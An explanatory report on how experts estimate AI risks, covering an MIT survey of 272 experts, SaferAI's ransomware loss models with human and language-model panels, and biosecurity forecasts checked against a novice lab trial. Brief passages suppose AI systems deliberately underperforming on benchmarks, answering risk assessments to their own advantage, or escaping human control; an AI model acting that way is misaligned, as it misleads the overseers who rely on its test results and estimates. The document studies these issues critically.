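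With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half. One panellist thought that races between companies would be fairly easy to moderate, for example if developers formed a mutual insurance company and policed each other through it. Another expected little improvement in power centralisation, because mitigations usually target safety and antitrust cases move slowly.

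The same people rated both scenarios, so the make-up of the panel can't explain the drop. But the researchers described the mitigations only briefly, to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, and they accept that panellists may have imagined different policies. One panellist noticed that the shift for overreliance was about five percentage points and asked whether people were just favouring round numbers. The drop is better evidence that the experts expect mitigations to help than of how much they would help.

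The panel rated AI users and the wider public as most vulnerable. It rated general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues think much of the disagreement about responsibility is about values and that more data would not settle it. One panellist, for example, compared holding regulators responsible for AI fraud to holding judges responsible for crime.

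### What counted as a catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable intangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold. Equating the two values each life at $100,000, whereas cost-benefit analyses in rich countries usually use figures in the millions. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The researchers acknowledge a mismatch in the other direction, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

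Some panellists thought AI had already crossed the financial threshold of $100 billion. Spread over five years, that is $20 billion a year, and one panellist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, this would count as a catastrophe even in a future where society was flourishing. Panellists who reasoned this way could put most of their points on "catastrophic" without expecting anything like a million deaths. The scale also describes that level as "economic collapse", and a panellist who went by that description might put no points there.

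The threshold was originally even lower, at $10 billion. In pilot tests, six experts completed the survey while thinking aloud, and some objected that this was too little for a catastrophe. Estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime already exceeded it. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels. At least one panellist asked where to put such a loss. The researchers knew about the gap but decided that a sixth level would make the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

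It was also unclear what to compare the harm with. One panellist gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Compared with a more accurate blood test, the formula causes deaths. But if those patients' insurance would not pay for the blood test, it is much less clear that the formula has made them worse off.

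Vasco Grilo raised a related objection in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), one of the researchers' announcement of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they changed little, AI might be associated with the risks only because people now use it in almost everything, not because it has increased them. To answer this, the survey would have had to measure how much AI adds to each risk, for example by having experts estimate the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack with and without AI.

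Another problem is that the 24 categories mix causes of harm with harms themselves. Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article published by MIT's business school. A race between developers comes near the beginning of a risk pathway, while a cyberattack comes near the end.

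Panellists handled such categories differently. One gave governance failure a 40% probability of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability of harm because other categories already covered its consequences. Both approaches are reasonable, but an average of the resulting estimates is hard to interpret.

### Means and medians

All of the catastrophe percentages are means, and panels with very different views can have the same mean. In one invented panel of ten people, everyone puts the probability of a catastrophe between 12% and 18%, and the mean and median are both 15%. In a second invented panel of ten, seven people say 2%, one says 6%, one says 50% and one says 80%. The mean is again 15%, but the median is 2% and nobody's estimate is close to 15%.

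A government could treat the first result as an agreed estimate. With the second, it would do better to ask what the two worried members know or assume that the other eight do not.

Saeri and colleagues report that their experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record. Their charts show only averaged distributions, so readers can't tell how closely the ratings for each risk resemble those of the second panel. The problem is greatest for risks with few raters. If 4 of the 34 people who rated environmental harm had been certain of a catastrophe and the other 30 had ruled it out, the mean would have been 11.8%, almost exactly what the experts actually gave with mitigations.

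The mean is still a sensible figure to act on when nobody knows which experts are right. Averaging the probabilities gives an equally weighted mixture of the experts' views, and in the tests on known answers, mixtures had smaller errors than averages of medians. The median would not reflect how worried the two alarmed members of the second panel are, since it would still be 2% if they had both said 7% instead of 50% and 80%. However, the mean does not show what a typical expert believes. Publishing the median and the spread of individual answers beside it would have shown that.

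### The chance of at least one catastrophe

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion because they did not ask experts for the joint probability, and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The study's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), adds that the categories overlap. For instance, a biological attack planned with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

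Overlap and correlation between the risks could considerably lower the chance of at least one catastrophe. If catastrophes occurred only together, that chance would be no higher than 21.5%, the probability of the most likely risk. But correlation does not change the expected number of categories in which a catastrophe occurs, which is the sum of the probabilities, or at least 1.8 for the 18 risks. For the chance of any catastrophe to be as low as 21.5%, each catastrophe would have to fall into more than eight categories on average.

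Anyone who finds that implausible must either accept a considerably higher total or conclude that some of the individual estimates are too high. No panellist has to accept the sum, because different people rated different risks. Asking everyone for the probability of at least one AI catastrophe would have shown whether the panel accepted what its separate answers imply.

### Who answered

The researchers recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to suggest colleagues, posted a public form where people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and colleague suggestions, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) took part. The other 109 panellists (about 40%) presumably came through the form and the professional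 networks.

The absence of the people who declined could matter a great deal if they tended to be less worried, but would matter little if they were just busy. For example, in a hypothetical field of 1,000 specialists, 200 put the probability of a catastrophe at 40% and 800 put it at 5%, so the average is 12%. If half of the worried group but only a tenth of the others answer a survey, it has 100 worried respondents and 80 others, and its average is 24%. The answers alone would not reveal the error. The direction of any bias in the real study is unknown, though the researchers concede that volunteers may be more worried than those who declined.

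Letting people rate only their own fields may have added to this effect, because specialists often choose fields whose problems they think are serious. It also makes the ranking less reliable, because different groups rated different risks. For example, 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks and 34 rated environmental harm, so a gap between those ratings may partly reflect differences between the raters. If everyone had rated a few of the same risks, the researchers could have measured how pessimistic each group was and adjusted for it.

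The panel also had gaps. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, while two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Only nine panellists worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, and 12 in government, so few probably had first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems or secret intelligence about threats.

The question about top concerns provides a partial check, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks. If people had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was a top concern for only 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer share a basic picture of the facts.

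Three of these five were also among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI differed most, ranking 8th among the concerns but 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that people may choose risks outside their own field because those risks are prominent, or that they may care about harms the severity scale does not capture. The data can't separate these explanations because the two questions differed in both content and respondents. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities rank highly on both measures, so they have the strongest claim to be the panel's priorities.

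The paper has 188 authors, many of whom were also panellists. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that two of the bank's employees were on the panel. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data, and nobody with a competing interest took part in the design or analysis. Two employees could hardly have changed the panel's averages. The overlap between authors and panellists matters more in practice, because many of the specialists best placed to criticise the study had helped to produce it.

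### Domain experts or forecasters

Saeri and colleagues defend their choice of participants by arguing that telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. They concede that forecasters might be better calibrated, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though for a much larger catastrophe of 800 million deaths.

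Their defence is convincing for the descriptions of the risks, since several of the panel's most useful comments, such as those on the financial threshold, depended on detailed knowledge. It is less convincing for the probabilities, because knowing a subject and expressing that knowledge in numbers are separate abilities. The survey had no seed questions to test which panellists could express their knowledge in numbers.

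The researchers offer one comparison, reporting that their averages were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This standard is loose, since a forecast of 2.2% would count as consistent with the panel's 21.5%. A question they cite from the forecasting website Metaculus also used different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and call 10% a reference level for comparing risks. But in their discussion they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing US guidelines for dams. For a million deaths, this argument could hold even if the estimate were far too high, because a 1% chance would still be alarming. The greater weakness is that the threshold for catastrophe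 combines deaths and financial losses. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion worldwide over five years calls for a very different response from a 10% chance of a million deaths, and the published figures do not show how much of the 10% belongs to each.

### How others have used the figures

Some accounts of the study misstated what its numbers mean. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) added that "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", but the 21.5% is an average probability of catastrophe, not a share of scientists. The article's summary also mentioned a million deaths without the financial threshold. On the project's own website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* could lead readers to a similar mistake. It describes the bars in a chart as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic",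 although the experts spread points over all five levels.

Companies and journalists have also used the study to argue for action. Airia, which sells software for managing AI, told customers that 18 of 24 risks exceed "intolerable" thresholds "today", presenting a five-year estimate as a current one. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that governments react quickly to security scares but neglect fairness, jobs and concentrated power. The panel's ratings partly support this, since inequality and power centralisation stayed above 10% even with mitigations, but the study did not measure how much attention governments pay to each risk.

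The researchers differ in emphasis. In the press release, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, calls the findings "a call to arms". Slattery told Burnham that the study identifies risks experts think deserve attention and does not claim that they will definitely happen. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further and attributes three policy conclusions to the experts: stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Individual panellists argued for such measures in their comments. But the survey did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so it can't show that the panel as a whole supports them.

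GlobeNewswire reports that the team will next examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses are in proportion to the experts' concerns. If the experts overestimated every risk equally, that would do little damage to the comparison. Errors in the ranking would do more, and these can arise when different groups of people rate different risks.

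## Nine cybersecurity experts estimate how AI changes an attack

Respondents to the MIT survey estimated the probability of a catastrophe from each risk as a whole. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a method that splits risks into parts experts can estimate separately. They also published models of nine kinds of cyberattack, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them. In that scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, locks its files and demands a ransom.

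### The scenario and its baseline

Combining every type of attacker, target and method on the researchers' lists would have produced 560 scenarios. They dropped duplicates and implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to make worse. Murray and colleagues justify favouring familiar attacks over entirely new ones by arguing that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is weaker for longer-term uses of the models.

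Each model multiplies frequency, probability of success and harm to get an expected yearly loss, as in the telephone fraud example. But the researchers split the frequency into the number of groups that carry out the attack and the number of attempts each group makes in a year. They also split the probability of success into stages, such as getting into the network, gaining control of it and extracting a payment, and assume that the attack fails if any stage fails.

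They first set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Criminals publish little about their operations, so even the number of groups took a chain of estimates, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lays out:

1. About 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers.
2. About 200 of them are teams of around ten people.
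3. Of those teams, 40% (80) attack companies of the right size.
4. Of those 80, 40% (32) both steal data and lock files.
5. Of those 32, 29% (about 10) break in by the method in the scenario.

Some of these shares are assumptions, and others come from industry surveys that measure different things. Multiplying them also assumes that teams of ten choose their methods in the same proportions as ransomware attackers in general. The researchers gave a wide range to reflect the uncertainty, from 1 group at the 5th percentile to 40 at the 95th.

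The number of attempts was also hard to estimate. A calculation from staff time gave six attacks a week. The researchers thought this was too many for ten people, so they halved it, to about 150 a year. Two other calculations gave 350 and 400, but both assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, which is itself one of the model's estimates. The researchers settled on 200. One published count of ransomware attempts worldwide would have implied 160,000 a year for each criminal, presumably because it included every automated scan or email.

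With these values, 10 groups would each make 200 attempts a year and succeed in 10% of them, breaking into 200 companies. In the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000, so ransoms would total $33 million a year, not counting the cost of repairing the damage.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one of them, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and someone who spots a planted error might still accept a moderate one. The researchers also worry that seeing a finished model anchors reviewers.

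### From a test score to a yearly loss

The nine experts judged hypothetical AI systems, each defined by the hardest task it could solve on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team needed to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It doesn't rank its tasks, so the researchers had a language model rank them and a cybersecurity expert check part of the result.

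They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. A typical question was: if this is the hardest task an AI system can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that system to succeed at this stage of the attack? "Can solve" meant succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Because the questions were framed this way, the answers remain usable when a new AI system appears: anyone can look up its benchmark score and find the corresponding risk.

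In practice, AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system for which the researchers had detailed BountyBench results had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To place it on their scale, they added up these ranks, which gave 113, and then found how many tasks they could count from the easiest before the sum of the ranks passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and the 15th would bring the total to 120, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

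Using puzzle results to predict how much AI would help with a crime requires an even larger inference. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, for example, so the experts had to use a system's hacking ability to estimate how much it would help in a ransom negotiation.

The experts gave a best guess and a range for every value, as in the IDEA protocol. The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to each answer, because multiplying the best guesses would give the wrong expected loss. For quantities, they used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the number of groups is most likely 10 and must lie between 1 and 40, the mean is 13.5. Ranges for such quantities often extend further above the best guess than below it, and multiplying best guesses then underestimates the expected loss.

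The researchers combined the factors using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each repetition, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible yearly losses. Its width shows how unsure the experts are about the average year, but not how bad an exceptionally bad year could be. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

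### What the experts answered

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in the two rounds of estimates and the online discussion between them.

The experts disagreed about what limits ransomware crime. Some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier for newcomers. Ransomware developers may demand a deposit from anyone who wants to use their software, and victims take a threat more seriously when they recognise the name behind it. Others expected newcomers to use old, freely available ransomware in countries with weak law enforcement. AI could automate the most time-consuming parts of an attack, but a group that attacks far more often is also more likely to attract attention. The experts were especially divided over payment. An AI system that is excellent at programming may be mediocre at negotiating, and whether a company pays may depend mainly on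 its own policy.

Lorenz and Fritz, who later analysed the individual answers, report the panel's final median estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks. The number of groups rises from 10 to 30, and the attempts per group rise from 200 to 400. Together, these changes would mean six times as many attempted attacks, even without any change in how often they succeed or how much damage they do.

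The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities, but not about probabilities, also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, perhaps partly because nobody has yet seen what criminals would do with such capable systems. But the SaferAI researchers point out that probabilities also cannot exceed 100%. If a stage of an attack already succeeds 70% of the time, an expert can raise that figure by less than half, but could multiply the number of groups by ten. The narrower spread for probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the experts know more about them.

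Disagreement about quantities has a large effect on the estimated total loss. In the simulations based on the human answers, the mean yearly loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, so it depended heavily on a minority of very high results. Because the simulations drew on each of the nine experts equally often, the answers of one or two experts could have produced most of those results.

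The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if their colleagues' disagreement made them doubt their own answers. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently stayed confident however unusual their answers were. This does not prove that they were overconfident, because the group may have been wrong.

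Two experts' answers looked odd. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. In a panel of nine, a single misunderstanding affects a ninth of the simulated results. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

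### How errors multiply

Small errors in the estimates for each stage can produce a large error in the result. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time. Estimating 60% for each stage instead gives 7.8%, which is about two and a half times too high. If the estimates for the number of groups, the attempts and the damage are each 20% too high as well, the expected loss is 4.3 times too high.

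Errors in different directions partly cancel out. If two of the five stages are overestimated at 0.6, two are underestimated at 0.4 and one is right, the product is 2.9%, close to the true 3.1%. Errors that push every stage in the same direction are more serious, as when a panel overrates AI in general, and asking about more stages does not correct them.

Estimates for each stage of an attack can be multiplied even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each estimate is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, as SaferAI's were. The calculation goes wrong if experts consider each stage in isolation, or if the analyst multiplies averages that hide a common cause affecting several stages.

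When one AI system helps at every stage of an attack and its ability is uncertain, the stages' chances of success rise and fall together. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and a new system is equally likely to be good, giving each stage a 70% chance of success, or poor, giving each a 30% chance. Each stage then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3.1%. But the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time with the good system and 0.2% with the poor one, which averages to 8.5%. Treating the stages as independent therefore makes the attack look almost three times less likely than it is. When an attacker has alternative routes, assuming independence makes success look more likely than it is. If two routes each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but 71% if both depend on the same uncertain system.

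SaferAI's method deals with part of the problem. All the estimates for a given calculation assume a stated level of AI capability, and the simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time. If half the panel put each stage's chance of success at 70% and the other half put it at 30%, the simulation would correctly arrive at an overall chance of 8.5%. However, it draws each stage separately from an expert's answers, so if she is unsure about every stage for the same reason, the result understates her uncertainty about the total. The model also leaves out the link between success and the number of attackers, although a crime that works more often should attract more criminals.

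Modelling all such links would take far more work. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten factors has 45. They add that estimating those correlations can add more uncertainty than it removes. Some common causes also lie outside any single scenario. If benchmark tests understate what AI systems can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or because the systems deliberately underperformed, all nine models underestimate the risk.

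Other simplifications push the result upwards. The researchers assumed that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. It is therefore unclear whether the estimate for a scenario is too high or too low overall.

### Panels simulated by language models

SaferAI's researchers found it hard to recruit human experts for even one scenario, and the other eight would have required thousands more estimates. For those eight, they instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and told it to answer in five roles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

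The human and simulated panels both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and within 15% at most, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. It therefore gave a much lower total risk, and in some comparisons its increase over the baseline was less than a tenth of the human panel's. Its members also disagreed less with one another. The human estimates became more uncertain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen, but the simulated estimates showed no such pattern.

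Overly narrow ranges can reverse a result. In two of the nine scenarios, the models implied that attacks were less harmful with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than with no AI at all. The simulated experts' stated reason was that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, but the researchers found that the shape of the ranges also contributed. For example, the earlier baseline, with a most likely value of 10 groups and limits of 1 and 40, has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but sets the limits at 8 and 14, the mean falls to 11, and AI seems to reduce the number of attackers.

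In *Scalable Delphi*, published in February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware session with two other language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report.) For an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks, the GPT-5.1 panel's median estimate was 27 criminal groups, close to the human panel's 30, while the Opus panel's was 175. The median estimates for attempts per group were 310 from the GPT-5.1 panel, 900 from the Opus panel and 400 from the human panel. Simulated panels are therefore not always more conservative than human ones. Both simulated panels cited the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, so their written reasons did not explain why their estimates of the number of groups differed more than sixfold.

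The choice of language model affected the answers more than the assigned role did. In the first round, answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and answers from the same role on different models by 4.8. These differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points after the simulated panellists saw a summary of the group's answers. Five roles on one model therefore provide little of the diversity of a five-expert panel.

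On one question, feedback also led a simulated panellist to abandon a correct interpretation. The worksheet listed the average ransom among victims who pay, $550,000, and the share who pay, 30%. Panellists were meant to estimate the size of a ransom when a victim pays. Four of the five simulated panellists on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims, which would have made the risk model count the 30% twice. On the Opus panel, the one panellist who had interpreted the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the group's average, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panellists started within 6% of $550,000.

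The episode also shows the best argument for simulated panels, which is that they are quick to correct and rerun. Lorenz and Fritz could trace the error through the written reasoning, correct the question and run the session again. A complete run of the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, whereas a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three or four months. Researchers can also add new evidence and see how the estimates change. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 elicitation about melting ice sheets and supplied measurements made since then, the simulated panel's estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

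The tests on known answers were also mostly favourable. In the experiment with hidden hacking results, the simulated panels' accuracy depended on relevant information. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true results turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. Memory did not explain the accuracy, since the errors were about three to four times as large when they asked the language models to recall the published results on one benchmark without any context. The stated ranges were less reliable and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

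Agreement between simulated and human experts is harder to interpret. In the earlier malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human group's by an average of 5 percentage points, but the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. A simulated panel can closely match one group even if both are wrong.

The main objection to using language models as estimators is that they are estimating what systems like themselves can do. Jackson and colleagues call this "epistemic circularity". If language models share a mistaken picture of their abilities, an estimate from one will contain the same mistake. More capable systems might also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and answer to their own advantage. Comparing several language models, as Lorenz and Fritz did, can reveal the quirks of individual models but not errors they all share. Policymakers may also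 trust such estimates less than those of human experts, even when the two are equally accurate.

The objection is less serious for the probability of a well-defined stage with a solid baseline, because simulated panels give answers close to human ones and researchers can test them on similar questions with known answers. It is more serious for quantities such as the number of criminals who will take up a new tool, which contribute heavily to the total. The models' estimates of that number differ several-fold, and there is no comparable record to test them against.

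### Problems that 22 specialists left open

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Several SaferAI researchers co-wrote the report. The participants aimed to identify obstacles to reliable risk models, and three of the problems they discussed apply directly to the ransomware study.

Participants thought that meaningful estimates require expertise both in AI and in the field where it might do harm, a combination few people have. Some suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but the group did not settle whether generalists can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack. The shortage of qualified experts should ease as more people become familiar with AI. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse in biology, which overlaps less with AI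 than cybersecurity does.

Nine scenarios are also a small sample of possible cyberattacks, and for threats such as AI systems escaping human control, there is no history to draw scenarios from. Participants concluded that many current models may in effect give only lower bounds on the total risk. A regulator has grounds to act if a reliable lower bound is already unacceptable, but a low estimate cannot show that a system is safe, because the model may have left out a dangerous scenario.

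Adding detail to each scenario would not solve this, and participants doubted that thin data could support more complex models. They preferred to build several simpler models on different assumptions and compare them. Two models might produce very different estimates of yearly damage but the same result for which defence would reduce it most, which is often what a decision-maker needs to know. A shared result is more convincing when the models use different experts and data.

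The models are hard to validate. Some catastrophes have no past records, and the records of ordinary cybercrime disagree about the damage and rarely show whether the attackers used AI. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, it also becomes harder to observe what attacks would look like without it. Participants suggested checking models in parts, for example by comparing the estimate for a single step with the result of a controlled trial. They also recommended testing how much the total changes when one uncertain value changes. This test shows which errors would matter most, but not whether the model contains them.

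Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions in advance. One of their models predicts that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If no rise appeared, that would be strong evidence against the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI systems, criminals' habits and companies' defences all change at the same time.

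## Biosecurity experts' forecasts and the trial that tested them

Researchers have checked two sets of predictions about AI and biology against later results. Most members of one panel predicted that AI would match expert virologists on a written test at least five years later than it did. A second panel expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did. Both panels also estimated the risk of an epidemic, so their errors affect how much anyone should trust those estimates.

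### Conditional forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran both surveys. In the earlier one, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%.

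That figure doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI. The researchers therefore also asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other event has happened. In the pathway they had in mind, an AI system becomes good at virology, people with little training use its advice to make a virus, and one of them causes an epidemic. Any point on such a chain can become a question of the form "If AI could do this in early 2026, how likely would an epidemic be in 2028?" Participants considered 13 capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers for two of them:

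| Assumption | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking their systems into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters' answers to the capability questions were similar. The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% suggests that the experts think defences at these two points would work. But the question told them to assume the safeguards were in place, so their answer does not account for the chance that governments never pass the law.

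An expert's conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with her overall forecast. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists by early 2026. Her overall figure should be the average of her risk estimates with and without that milestone, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. She can't give the milestone more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If she gives it 10%, her estimate of the risk without it must be about 0.17%. Medians across many people need not follow this rule exactly, but these are consistent with it, since most of the experts thought the capabilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

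The gap between 0.3% and 1.5% may reflect more than the effect of the capability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts. Decision-makers want to know what a change would cause, but they can't learn that from the forecast. An expert who expects AI to match the virologists in 2032 has to imagine it happening six years early. She may reasonably infer that AI is advancing faster than she thought in every field, including others that would help an attacker. Her 1.5% then includes the risk from those other advances, so preventing AI from learning virology would not bring the risk back to 0.3%.

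### The virology test

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed the troubleshooting test, called the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test scored 22% on average, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Survey participants forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, and their median answer was after 2030. Because the experts had linked this result to a large rise in risk, Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to measure how well real teams did. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

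Both forecasts depended on how fast AI improves, so the two misses are not independent. The virology forecast also required participants to guess how well the teams would perform, because nobody had yet measured them. A participant who overrated the teams would have given a date that was too late, even with a perfect forecast of AI's progress.

The early arrival also tests the conditional forecasts. If participants had followed them, the news about o3 would have raised the typical risk estimate from 0.3% to around 1.5%. Later in 2025, the institute asked a second panel about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median estimate was again 0.3%.

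The two panels' membership differed, so this doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. AI companies had also tightened their safeguards in 2025, which might have offset part of the increase. But the milestone may have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than it did once AI had passed it. In that case, a policy that ties emergency measures to a conditional forecast could lose support just when the condition is met.

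### The trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether beginners could put an AI system's advice to use in a laboratory. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

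The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which together stand in for the work of producing a virus. Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict that share for each group in the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

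| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Bad luck can't explain the error in the forecast for the AI group. If each of the 77 people had had a 27% chance of success, about 21 would have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been only about 0.4%. The forecast for the internet group was more consistent with the result. If the true rate had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes would have been about 9%.

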